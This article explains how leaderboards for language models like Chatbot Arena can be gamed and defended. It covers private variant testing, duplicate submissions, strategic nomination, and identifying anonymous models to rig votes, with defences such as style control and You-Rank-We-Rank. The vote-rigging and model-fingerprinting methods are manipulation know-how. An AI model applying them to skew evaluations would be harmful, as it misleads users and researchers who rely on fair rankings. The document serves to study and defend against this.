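The arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues call the 205 "silently deprecated" because the organisers had not told the developers. The practice affected 80% of proprietary models and about 88% of open-weight models.

Retiring models can distort the ranking because the prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In one of the researchers' simulations, model B beats model D in 90% of battles on one type of task but only 20% on another. If the arena retires D before the second type becomes common, D's record against B consists mostly of defeats. D's rating then ends up too low and B's too high, and the arena's weighting of votes can't correct this because the missing battles never took place.

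### The arena's reply

LMArena first answered that it publishes only the score of the model a lab releases, so a lab can't simply report its highest private score. Willison was disappointed, because a lab could still test dozens of models, publish the one with the highest score and keep the other scores secret. LMArena's rule prevents a lab from advertising a score for a model nobody can use, but it doesn't correct for luck in the score of the model the lab picks.

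In a longer reply, Arena disputed six of the paper's claims. It objected most strongly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points. That figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how much the variants differed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. The paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. For 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, the method in the example above gives about 14 points, close to Arena's figure. Arena was right that luck adds much less than 100 points, but 11 points can decide first place when the leaders are close.

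LMArena added that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements", and that it is good for a benchmark to help labs find their best models. This is true of variants that give better answers, but it overlooks variants that only sound better, even though LMArena had criticised Meta a few weeks earlier for not making clear that its entry was customised for human preference.

Singh and colleagues wrote that an unstated policy on private testing had favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The rules LMSYS (2024) published described private tests, but only of "an unreleased model", in the singular. Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that labs could test several. The rules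 therefore disclosed private testing, but a small lab could hardly have guessed from them that it could test 27 variants at once.

The paper had also put the share of open models at 8.8%, whereas Arena counted 40.9%, mostly because they defined "open" differently. The current version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for others with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%.

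Arena pointed out that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so it does not apply to the arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. But a strong correlation among models that nobody tuned to the test doesn't guarantee that a gain from tuning will carry over. Arena also dismissed the gap between identical copies as ordinary statistical noise. It said the data shares were unequal because it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience, and large labs often had several of them.

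Singh and colleagues stood by their main findings and presented them at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2025. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the 112% figure but refers to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

### Testing rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues had recommended five changes. The table compares them with Arena's policy as it stood in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
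|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant | Only the lab receives private scores, and it may withdraw a variant during the test |
| Limit the number of private variants | Labs may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No quotas |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
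| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena began its list of retired models in June 2025. It may retire a model if, for example, the public can no longer use it, its developer has released a newer one in the same series, or several companies offer better models at lower prices. The rule on pairings has also become fairer, at least as written. The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still listed more frequent battles for new and leading models as an example of a possible adjustment.

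Arena has become less open about votes. It now releases only a fraction of them, whereas an earlier version of its policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025.

Arena originally planned to mark a score as preliminary only if the lab had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025, it has labelled every model that a lab tested anonymously before release, but it doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove the label or whether it then drops the earlier votes. Dropping them would remove the bias completely and would be technically simple. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

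Arena now also has rules to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. A lab that wants a score at an early release must confirm that the tested and final models are identical, make the model public within two weeks, and keep it available for at least 30 days. Once Arena has begun to test a public model, the lab can't stop the test to avoid a bad result. But a lab can still enter a model tuned to voters' taste, as long as it also releases that model.

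### Style control

Arena's main defence against such tuning is style control, a change to the Bradley-Terry fit. For each battle, a computer measures how the two answers differ in length and in their use of headings, bold text and lists. The fit then estimates how much these differences affect votes, along with the strength of each model. With one style feature, the chance that the first model wins becomes

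P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − w × d))

where a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in style between their answers, and w is the effect of that difference on voters. Suppose d is the difference in length, measured in standard deviations, and w turns out to be 0.25. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival then gets an advantage worth about 43 Elo points. The fit attributes those points to length and leaves them out of the model's strength.

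Arena has used the same technique to correct for other biases. In May 2026, it added terms for battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. These correct for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left and for the advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Style affected votes differently on the search leaderboard, so LMArena returned that leaderboard to the ordinary fit in August 2025.

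Style control can correct only for the features it measures, and flattery, jokes, confidence and a friendly tone are much harder to count than headings. The experimental version of Maverick still ranked fifth with style control, three places lower than without it. Style control also doesn't distinguish between longer answers that people prefer because they look impressive and those they prefer because they contain more useful information, so it may penalise a model for being thorough. Nor does it correct for luck, because a variant can win extra votes by chance without writing any differently from the others.

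### Correcting the leader's score

Statisticians call the overstatement of the highest score the winner's curse. It affects fixed tests as well as arenas, and it can occur even if every lab submits only one model, because the leader is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, developed a correction for it. For SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix 500 real software problems, it works like this:

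1. Draw 268 of the 500 problems at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the systems on them.
2. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 problems from its score on the random draw. The difference shows how much the draw flattered it.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the average.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on the full test contain less luck than scores on a smaller draw.

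The result was 0.9 percentage points, which lowered the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also used the random draws to group systems whose order was uncertain, and 13 of the 173 systems fell into the top group.

Across 14 tests, the correction to the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test with only 50 tasks. When systems were ranked on half of each test and scored again on the other half, the correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction can still be inaccurate when the true differences between systems are about as large as the noise.

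The method requires the results of every system in the competition, and Xu and colleagues warn that selective reporting can add further bias. If a lab tests 27 variants and publishes one, the calculation counts it as one entry and doesn't account for the luck the lab gained by choosing among them. An arena could correct for this because it has all the private scores, but outsiders can't.

### Training every model before the test

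The correction also leaves in place any advantage from training a model specifically for a test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study why developers do this. In the mathematical model, each developer decides how much to train for the test, higher places bring larger rewards, and each extra hour of training helps less than the last.

Suppose a weaker model is just behind a stronger one, and a little training for the test would put it ahead. If neither developer has done any, the weaker model's developer gains by starting, which gives the stronger model's developer a reason to respond. If that developer trains so much that its rival can't catch up, the rival saves money by giving up. The stronger model's developer then no longer needs the extra training, but once it stops, the weaker model can overtake again. Chen and colleagues prove that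 whenever overtaking costs less than the higher place is worth, at least one developer would gain by changing its budget, whatever fixed budgets the developers have chosen.

One recommended defence is an existing method called tune-before-test, in which the organisers train every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. Further training by a developer then changes the score very little. If the organisers train the models enough, the only stable outcome in a mathematical model is that no developer trains specially for the test and the ranking reflects general ability.

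Chen and colleagues illustrated this with five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on a test that asks what a pronoun refers to. Without tuning, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would have let one model overtake the next. After every model had been trained for 3,000 steps, one would have needed at least 384,668 more to overtake the next. The 384,668 figure is very uncertain because the researchers extrapolated it from curves fitted to only 3,000 steps. The proof also assumes that luck doesn't affect scores and that developers know how good their rivals are.

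Organisers can use this method only if they can train the models, and labs with closed models may not allow that. An arena could in principle train every model on the same past conversations, which would remove much of the advantage of tuning to voters' taste. But it would then rank models that differ from the ones the public uses, which was the original complaint about Llama 4.

### Choosing the prompt instead of the model

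A developer can also benefit from selection without changing its model. MTEB is a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that computers can search or group them by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction with each text, and developers can choose the instruction for their own entry. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks with about 40 reasonable instructions per task.

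bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instruction for each task and the other models kept their default ones. Any of the six models could come first if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst, but on the real leaderboard developers can't choose the instructions for their rivals' models. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be higher than the median across the tested instructions. A developer could produce this result without meaning to mislead anyone, by reporting scores from whichever instruction worked best during development.

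The study covered only small models and English texts, and other AI models wrote the instructions. Arena's April 2026 policy made a similar kind of selection possible by letting the developer of a public model choose the system prompt, a hidden instruction that can affect the style of every answer. The October 2026 policy no longer includes this option.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend testing each model with several instructions and reporting the range of scores. A good instruction can improve results by up to 10 percentage points with almost no extra effort. Reporting the best score beside the typical one would show users how much they could gain by finding a good instruction.

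## Submitting copies of a model to an arena

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B in Chatbot Arena without disclosing that they were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

Each score had a 95% confidence interval of about ±21 points, so Arena's reply that the gap was within the expected noise was reasonable. Two identical models with intervals this wide finish 12 points apart on average, and about one pair in four differs by 17 points or more. But anyone who enters a model twice can benefit from this noise by advertising the better score, which will on average be about 6 points too high.

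When someone submits two copies of a model, both stay on the public leaderboard, so the submitter gains only because people notice a company's best model and largely ignore the rest. A lab that tests private variants before a release benefits from luck in much the same way, but it also keeps the other scores secret.

### Why an extra copy pays

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when submitting copies of a model is worthwhile. It assumes conditions that favour the arena, in which voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, every pair of models gets the same number of votes, and unlimited votes would reveal one correct ranking. It also assumes that submitters want first place, either in the overall ranking or in a narrower one, such as the ranking of open-weight models or of models below a certain price.

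Under these assumptions, adding a copy has two effects. The copy collects its own votes, which gives the submitter another chance at a lucky score. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, and it can only help the submitter. The copy also competes with the other models, which changes their scores, including the original's. This new-competitor effect can help or hurt the submitter, but Hays and colleagues prove that it is small when there are many models and many votes for each pair of models.

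Their main theorem gives conditions under which the extra chance outweighs the new competition. Suppose that on each of some leaderboards that matter to its submitter, a model has at least a 5% chance of coming first, and there is at least a 5% chance that none of the submitter's models comes first. Then, if there are enough models and enough votes for each pair, the submitter gains on average by entering another copy. Copying isn't worthwhile if the model has no hope of winning or is already certain to win. The theorem holds for any fixed percentage, but a smaller one may require more models and votes.

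The theorem requires many votes to make the new-competitor effect small. Luck disappears when votes are unlimited, but it still matters in the theorem because of the 5% condition. As votes accumulate, only models of nearly equal strength continue to meet that condition.

The gain can be large. If n submitters each have one equally good model and one of them enters k copies, that submitter's chance of first place is

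k / (k + n − 1)

If ten submitters each enter one equally strong model, each has a 10% chance of ranking first. If one of them enters five copies, there are 14 entries, and that submitter's chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%. Each of the others falls to 1/14, or about 7%. If all ten enter five copies, each submitter's chance returns to 10%, but the arena now has 50 entries to test. With the same total number of votes, each entry gets a fifth as many as before, and the standard error of each score more than doubles.

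Submitting copies can also put a worse model first. Suppose model A is truly 10 points weaker than model B, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, as it would after about 1,200 votes. A single entry of A has a 24% chance of finishing above B. If A is entered five times and the errors in the entries' scores are independent, the chance that at least one finishes above B is 55%.

### Simulated gains on Arena's leaderboards

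Hays and colleagues estimated how much submitting copies could improve a model's rank on the real leaderboards. They treated Arena's published scores on January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated votes, using each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair. They then repeated the simulation with one to five extra copies of each model. They measured the gain as the difference between the best rank among the copies and the model's rank without copies.

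Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. Each further copy also helped, but slightly less than the one before. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and multi-turn conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models on average. On these, one extra copy could raise certain models by about eight places on average. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller because it had more votes per pair.

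Submitting copies also helps more when models' scores are close together. When Hays and colleagues wrote their paper, the top model on Arena beat the model in 20th place in only 58% of battles, a difference of about 56 Elo points. If the models between them were evenly spaced, neighbours would be about 3 points apart, so a few points of luck could move a model up a place or more. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing in the simulation. Scores are further apart at both ends, and a model that never finishes below third can rise at most two places.

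The simulation gave every new copy a full set of votes, which a real arena would have to take from other models or collect from additional users. It also ranked models without allowing ties. Arena's rank spread would show that two copies may be equally good, but a copy that scores higher by luck also gets a better spread, because the spread depends on its score.

### The You-Rank-We-Rank rule

An arena could try to find copies and remove them, but it often cannot inspect a company's model, and a submitter can change a copy slightly to make it look different. The notebook that added random noise to another Kaggle entrant's adapter worked this way. Hays and colleagues therefore designed a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't require anyone to recognise copies:

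1. Each submitter ranks its own models from best to worst.
2. The arena collects votes and fits the Bradley-Terry model as usual.
3. The arena goes down each submitter's list. If a model scores above one that its submitter ranked higher, the arena lowers it to that model's score.
4. The arena ranks all the models by these corrected scores. The submitter's own list decides ties between its models.

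Suppose a submitter enters two copies of a model, which score 1210 and 1195. Under the ordinary method, its best score is 1210. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, its best score is that of the copy it listed first. If that copy scored 1210, both scores stay the same. If that copy scored 1195, the other copy's score is lowered to 1195. Since the copies are identical, the submitter could only guess which would score higher, so its best score is 1202.5 on average, the same as with a single entry.

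The rule has to use the lower score, not an average. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has tried a related method in which authors rank their own papers. When the reviewers' scores conflict with an author's ranking, this method in effect averages those scores. In the example, averaging would give a submitter that listed the wrong copy first 1202.5 for both copies instead of 1195. Its best score would be either 1210 or 1202.5, which averages 1206.25, so the submitter would still benefit from copying.

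Hays and colleagues prove that submitters gain little from copying under You-Rank-We-Rank, whatever order they report. With enough models and s votes per pair, copying can raise a submitter's expected reward by at most on the order of 1/√s compared with entering each distinct model once. This possible gain comes from the new-competitor effect, which the rule doesn't remove. In the simulation based on Arena's scores, the average gain from copying fell to about zero, although a few models still rose by up to two places.

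The rule also makes the scores more accurate if submitters rank their models correctly, because it combines the votes with something the submitter knows, such as that its large model is better than its small one. The rule would leave the true strengths unchanged, since they already follow a correct ranking. The lowest of several estimated scores differs from the lowest true strength by no more than the largest error among those estimates, so the rule never increases the largest error in the scores.

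In the simulations, You-Rank-We-Rank came closer to the correct order than the ordinary method on all six leaderboards. Hays and colleagues then added random mistakes to the submitters' lists, which they measured by how many swaps of neighbouring models would restore the correct order. The rule remained more accurate than the ordinary method in most cases, and was less accurate only when the lists needed about 300 swaps, roughly the number of models.

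### When submitters misreport their order

A submitter that competes on more than one leaderboard may have a reason to lie about the order of its models. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight model. Neither can win overall, but the open-weight model might win among open-weight models. The company correctly ranks the closed model first. If the closed model scores only 1190 by chance and the open-weight model scores 1200, the rule lowers the open-weight model's score to 1190, and it may lose first place among open-weight models. The company can prevent this by listing the open-weight model first.

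If a company falsely puts a weak model at the top of its list, the rule pulls all its other models down to that model's score, and more votes won't correct this. An honest company can do the same by accident if it doesn't know which of its models is better. Hays and colleagues show that lying brings almost no benefit once there are enough votes, but by then there is little need for the rule.

One variant applies the rule only to models whose confidence intervals overlap. If the intervals extended 21 points either way, those of the two copies at 1210 and 1195 would overlap, so the rule would still remove the gain from copying. But the intervals of two models 50 points apart would not overlap, so the arena would rely on the votes and ignore the submitter's order. With enough votes, this variant gives the correct ranking whatever the submitters report. Its protection against copying is slightly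 weaker, because some of the confidence intervals have a small chance of not containing the models' true strengths.

Another variant applies the rule separately on each leaderboard. The closed model can't appear on the open-weight leaderboard, so its bad luck no longer affects the open-weight model there. Hays and colleagues prove that, under this variant, submitters who enter each model once have no reason to lie, even with few votes. But the arena has to define every leaderboard in advance, and two models may appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards, which could confuse readers.

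Companies could use private tests to find their best models before ranking them. This would be safe only if the arena discarded the test votes. Otherwise, a company could test several copies of a model, rank the copy with the luckiest votes first and keep those votes.

None of these variants prevents a submitter from entering copies one after another. The submitter could enter a copy, wait for its score and, if that is disappointing, enter a new copy at the top of its list. The old copy's score can't lower the new one's, so the submitter can continue until a copy gets a high score by chance. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work. An arena can't simply forbid companies to put new models at the top of their lists, because most new models belong there.

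Enforcing the rule also requires knowing which models belong to the same submitter. A company that enters its second copy through an apparently independent firm avoids the rule. The Ladder algorithm has the same weakness when one team has several accounts.

### How copies of another model can help

A submitter can also gain by copying someone else's model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategic nomination. To raise model A above model B, the manipulator submits copies of a third model, C, that does well against B but badly against A. Each copy gives A many wins and B fewer. The copies can finish near the bottom of the leaderboard, because their own rank doesn't matter to the manipulator.

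Submitting copies of a model can manipulate ratings because the Bradley-Terry model is closely related to the Borda count. In this voting rule, every voter ranks all the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate below it. If every pair of models has the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models by total wins, just as the Borda count does.

Hays and colleagues prove that a competitor with a higher fitted strength must also have more wins. In the best fit, the number of wins the rating model predicts for each competitor equals its actual number of wins, and a competitor with a higher fitted strength has more predicted wins. The result may not hold if some pairs have more votes than others, but Arena weights its votes to make up for uneven pairing.

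An election with five voters shows the weakness. Three voters prefer B to A, and two prefer A to B, so B wins by 3 points to 2. Then somebody nominates C. A's two supporters rank the candidates A, C, B, while B's three supporters rank them B, A, C. A gets 2 points from each of its supporters and 1 from each of B's, for a total of 7. B gets 2 points from each of its supporters and none from A's, for a total of 6. A now wins, although three of the five voters still prefer B to A.

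The same thing happens if an arena collects these preferences as separate votes on pairs. A wins 40% of its votes against B and all of its votes against C, an average of 70%. B wins 60% of its votes against each opponent. A Bradley-Terry fit would therefore put A first.

Fleisig and colleagues tested strategic nomination on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each target, they searched for the model whose copies would help it most, added up to ten copies, and refitted the ranking. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most gains were between one and seven places. Models just below a cluster of slightly higher scores were the easiest to move up. The search for all 55 targets took less than five minutes on one processor.

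These gains are probably too high. The researchers gave each copy exactly the same results as the original, including any luck in them. An average pair of models had only about 70 votes, so the recorded win rate was typically off by about 6 percentage points, and ten copies repeat that error ten times. The researchers also chose the most helpful model after seeing its results, which favours models whose votes helped the target by chance. A real copy would collect new votes and lose some of this apparent usefulness.

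A company's ordinary product line can have a similar effect even if the company doesn't intend to manipulate the ratings. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time and compared the order of the remaining models. Including a family could move another model by one to four places. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked two places higher among other companies' models when the rest of the Claude family was in the data. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for some of these shifts but not all.

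### Giving less weight to low places

Fleisig and colleagues propose a different voting rule, the harmonic Borda count, as a defence. A voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Moving a rival from second place to fifth then lowers its score by much less than under the ordinary rule. The table shows the five voters' results under both rules as more copies of C are added in the same places.

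| Entries of C | Borda: A | Borda: B | Harmonic: A | Harmonic: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 17 | 12 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

One entry of C is enough to put A ahead under the ordinary Borda count, but the harmonic rule requires three. There is some evidence from real elections in two Pacific countries, Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count, and Nauru, which uses the harmonic version. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found strategic nomination in both countries but judged it far less effective in Nauru.

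Voters on an arena don't rank all the models, so the researchers had to adapt the rule. They first ranked the models by how many others each one beat. They then counted every win by the model in place r as

(1 − β) + β / r

of a normal win and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these weighted wins. If β is 0, all wins count equally. If β is 0.75, a win by the top model still counts fully, but a win by the tenth counts only 0.325. The researchers measured the largest gain each model could get from strategic nomination at several values of β. The last column compares the new ranking with the ordinary one, and a value of 1 means that the order is the same.

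| β | Average gain in places | Largest gain in places | Agreement with ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which reduces the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A β of 0.5 reduces both gains and changes the honest ranking less, so it may be the better compromise.

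The weighting also favours models already near the top. Suppose the first-ranked and tenth-ranked models split 100 battles evenly. With β at 0.75, the first model's 50 wins still count as 50, but the tenth model's count as about 16. The fit would treat an even match as a clear victory for the leader. The researchers write that the general effects of harmonic weighting on rankings still need study. They also suggest the simpler defence of stopping anyone from submitting many similar models at once.

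### Copies that matter even with unlimited votes

More votes reduce the lottery-ticket effect, but copies can still change a ranking. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example that doesn't depend on luck. The paper is about training language models on human preferences, which often involves fitting a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between answers.

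The example has three options, a, b and c, and three groups of people who rank them differently. Over the whole population, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. The table shows each option's average win rate against the others, before and after somebody adds an exact copy of c.

| | a | b | c | Copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 54% | 50% | 46% | – |
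| With the copy | 51% | 55% | 47% | 47% |

Adding the copy of c moves first place from a to b, because b does well against c and now faces both c and its copy. Nobody's opinion has changed and the win rates are exact, so more votes would not restore the original order. Supporters of b could enter the copy deliberately to produce this result, which would be strategic nomination.

A voting rule satisfies independence of clones if adding a clone never changes the winner, except perhaps from one clone to another. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the usual way of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to human preferences does not satisfy it.

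In Hays and colleagues' setting, unlimited votes would solve the problem because all voters share one true ranking. A higher-ranked model does better against every opponent than a lower-ranked one does, so adding copies of an opponent can't reverse their order. Copies can change the order of two models only if some opponent does better against the higher-ranked model than against the lower-ranked one. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, c is such an opponent because it beats a more often than it beats b.

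This can easily happen on a real arena, where people want different things. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that one score per model cannot represent users who disagree about what makes a good answer. In one of their examples, 60% of users rank six models in one order and 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley-Terry ranking follows the majority, so the minority's favourite comes last. Haghtalab and colleagues propose moving such a model into the top places, but they do not study copies. Copies could not change the order in this example, because the higher-ranked of any two models beats the other in direct comparison and does at least as well against every other model. Disagreement makes it possible for copies to change the order, but whether they do depends on the results between particular models.

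To limit the effect of copies, Procaccia and colleagues give similar options less weight. They describe each option by a set of features and place it on a map, where similar options are close together. An option's weight is the share of the map that lies closer to it than to any other option. When somebody adds a near-copy of an option, the two split roughly the weight the original had, and the other weights hardly change. The researchers prove that a very close copy barely affects the scores.

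A test of the weighted method used descriptions of Paris written by an AI model, which also imitated three kinds of reader. Adding near-copies changed the most highly rated topic from romance to art under the usual method, but left the scores about the same under the weighted method. An arena operator using the weighted method would need a way to measure how similar two models are, and submitters could then try to make copies look different. The method would also not prevent a submitter from benefiting from luck, since each copy still collects its own votes.

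Another option is to compare models two at a time. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that a majority comparison between two models doesn't depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. But majorities can form a cycle, as they do with a, b and c, and a cycle doesn't give a ranking.

A voting rule called Ranked Pairs breaks such cycles. It accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. In the example, it accepts that a is above b and that b is above c, then skips the narrower win of c over a. It therefore puts a first, with or without the copy of c. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Ranked Pairs protects the winner from clones in an ordinary election, where every voter ranks all the candidates.

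That study also tested ranking methods on artificial data with a limited number of comparisons. Adding clones to expand the field from 8 agents to 16 generally made the rankings less accurate. A version of Elo was among the better methods. A rule that is immune to clones in theory can therefore still rank agents inaccurately when there are few votes.

### Whether anyone has done it

There is no well-documented case of a company secretly entering copies of a model on a live arena to raise its rank. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies, but they did it to measure the effect and published the results. Hays and colleagues used simulated votes. Fleisig and colleagues decided for ethical reasons not to manipulate live rankings.

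Entrants in other competitions have thought of the idea. In *Multiple dead submissions*, on a forum of the competition platform AIcrowd, joe_booth remarked that his agent could reach a certain score on each test and should eventually do so on all of them if he submitted it often enough. An organiser replied that this "wouldnt exactly be in the spirit of the competition" and would delay other participants' entries. The exchange doesn't show that he did this, and the contest scored entries separately rather than against each other.

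Several entries from one company are normal on Arena and don't indicate copying. In July 2026, for example, Arena added claude-opus-5-high and claude-opus-5-max to its text leaderboard. Their names identify them as versions of one model, and they may differ in quality, but Anthropic still gets two chances of a lucky score.

Submitting a copy secretly would be harder, because Arena's October 2026 policy admits only public models. A company would have to offer the same model to the public under two names, and users might notice. The company could disguise the copy as a minor update, but private testing is easier.

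The October policy also restricts the leaderboard to "first-party" models, which the April version did not do. This presumably prevents a company from entering a copy of another developer's model, the most direct form of strategic nomination. But neither version limits how many public models a developer may list or requires them to differ from each other.

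## Rigged votes and chosen prompts on Chatbot Arena

A voter can change a model's rank on an arena without submitting any models. A dishonest voter must first identify which of the two anonymous answers came from the model they want to help, then vote for that answer whether or not it is better. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested both steps on past data from Chatbot Arena. In their simulation, about 700 rigged votes moved a model from second place to first.

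The researchers reported the weakness to the arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. One of the researchers, Angelopoulos, is now Arena's chief executive.

### Recognising an anonymous model

The easiest way to identify a model is to ask it. When Huang and colleagues asked seven models to identify themselves, each gave its own name or its developer's more than 90% of the time. But the arena discards votes on answers that name a model, so an attacker has to rely on subtler clues.

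One such clue is wording. The researchers collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple program to tell one model's answers from all the others by their words. With the most revealing kinds of prompt, the program was right more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A detector that is 95% accurate is less useful on a real arena, because most battles do not include the target model. With 129 models, a given model appears in about 16 of every 1,000 battles. A detector with a 5% error rate would find about 15 of those 16, but it would also raise a false alarm in about 96 battles between other models. Most of the attacker's votes would therefore go to the wrong models. These votes would do the target little harm because they would be spread across the leaderboard, but they would give the arena more evidence of odd behaviour. The vote counts in the paper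 are only about 1.5% of the prompts submitted, which suggests they leave out the false alarms.

In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a language model to recognise the target's answers. Given pairs of answers to arena users' prompts, it picked the target's answer 95% of the time on average across three targets, compared with 82% for a method based on word counts. Each pair contained exactly one answer from the target, so this test did not measure false alarms either.

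Images are also easy to trace to the model that made them. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) generated more than 150,000 images with 19 models, using 280 prompts from a public image leaderboard. They compared each new image with examples that every model had produced from the same prompt. This identified the right model about 87% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With five especially revealing prompts, accuracy rose to about 99%. An image arena therefore could not keep its models anonymous even by choosing all the prompts itself. Naseh and colleagues did not simulate any votes, so their study covers only the first step of an attack, which is identifying the model.

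A developer hardly needs these methods to recognise its own model. Huang and colleagues point out that it can record the answers its servers send and look for a match.

### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues simulated an attack, starting from real voting records. The attacker submitted prompts, voted whenever the detector reported the target model, and skipped the other battles. After every 1,000 prompts, the researchers refitted the Bradley-Terry model to see whether the target had reached the chosen rank.

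| Model | Move | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker submits about 65 prompts for each vote because the target model rarely appears. Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions. Pushing the May 2024 version of GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125 votes, partly because it already had 77,509 honest votes.

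The effect of existing votes follows from the Bradley-Terry fit. Against equally strong opponents, a model with n votes has a total information of n/4. An extra win is half a win more than the fit predicted, so it raises the model's strength by about 0.5 ÷ (n/4), or 2/n. In Elo points, each added win is worth roughly

350 / n

To gain 5 points, a model with 20,000 votes needs about 290 rigged wins, while one with 2,000 votes needs only 29.

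New models' ratings are therefore the easiest to change, and new models may also appear more often. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) sent 100 prompts to the live arena in October 2024. A fifth of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, which its developer released two days later. Anyone trying to rig votes for Yi-Lightning that week would have waited far less for it to appear than the attacker in the simulation.

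### Why votes on other models matter

An attacker who votes only in battles that include the target model wastes almost all their prompts. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that votes in other battles can also help the target, by lowering its rivals' ratings.

Suppose an arena uses Elo ratings with K set to 4. Model A has 1200 points, B has 1205 and C has 1100. B's expected score against C is 0.65, so B drops 4 × 0.65, or 2.6 points, if it loses to C. An attacker who wants to help A votes for C in two battles against B, even though B gave the better answer both times.

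| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1200 | 1205 | 1100 |
| After B's first false loss | 1200 | 1202.4 | 1102.6 |
| After B's second false loss | 1200 | 1199.9 | 1105.1 |

A is now ahead of B without having taken part in either battle.

In a Bradley-Terry fit, two votes would matter much less, because B's score depends on its whole record. If B already had 20,000 votes, each false loss to C would lower its score by about 0.02 points, and closing the 5-point gap would take around 220 of them. These votes can also raise A's score, because C's unexpected wins make C look stronger and A's earlier wins against C then count for more.

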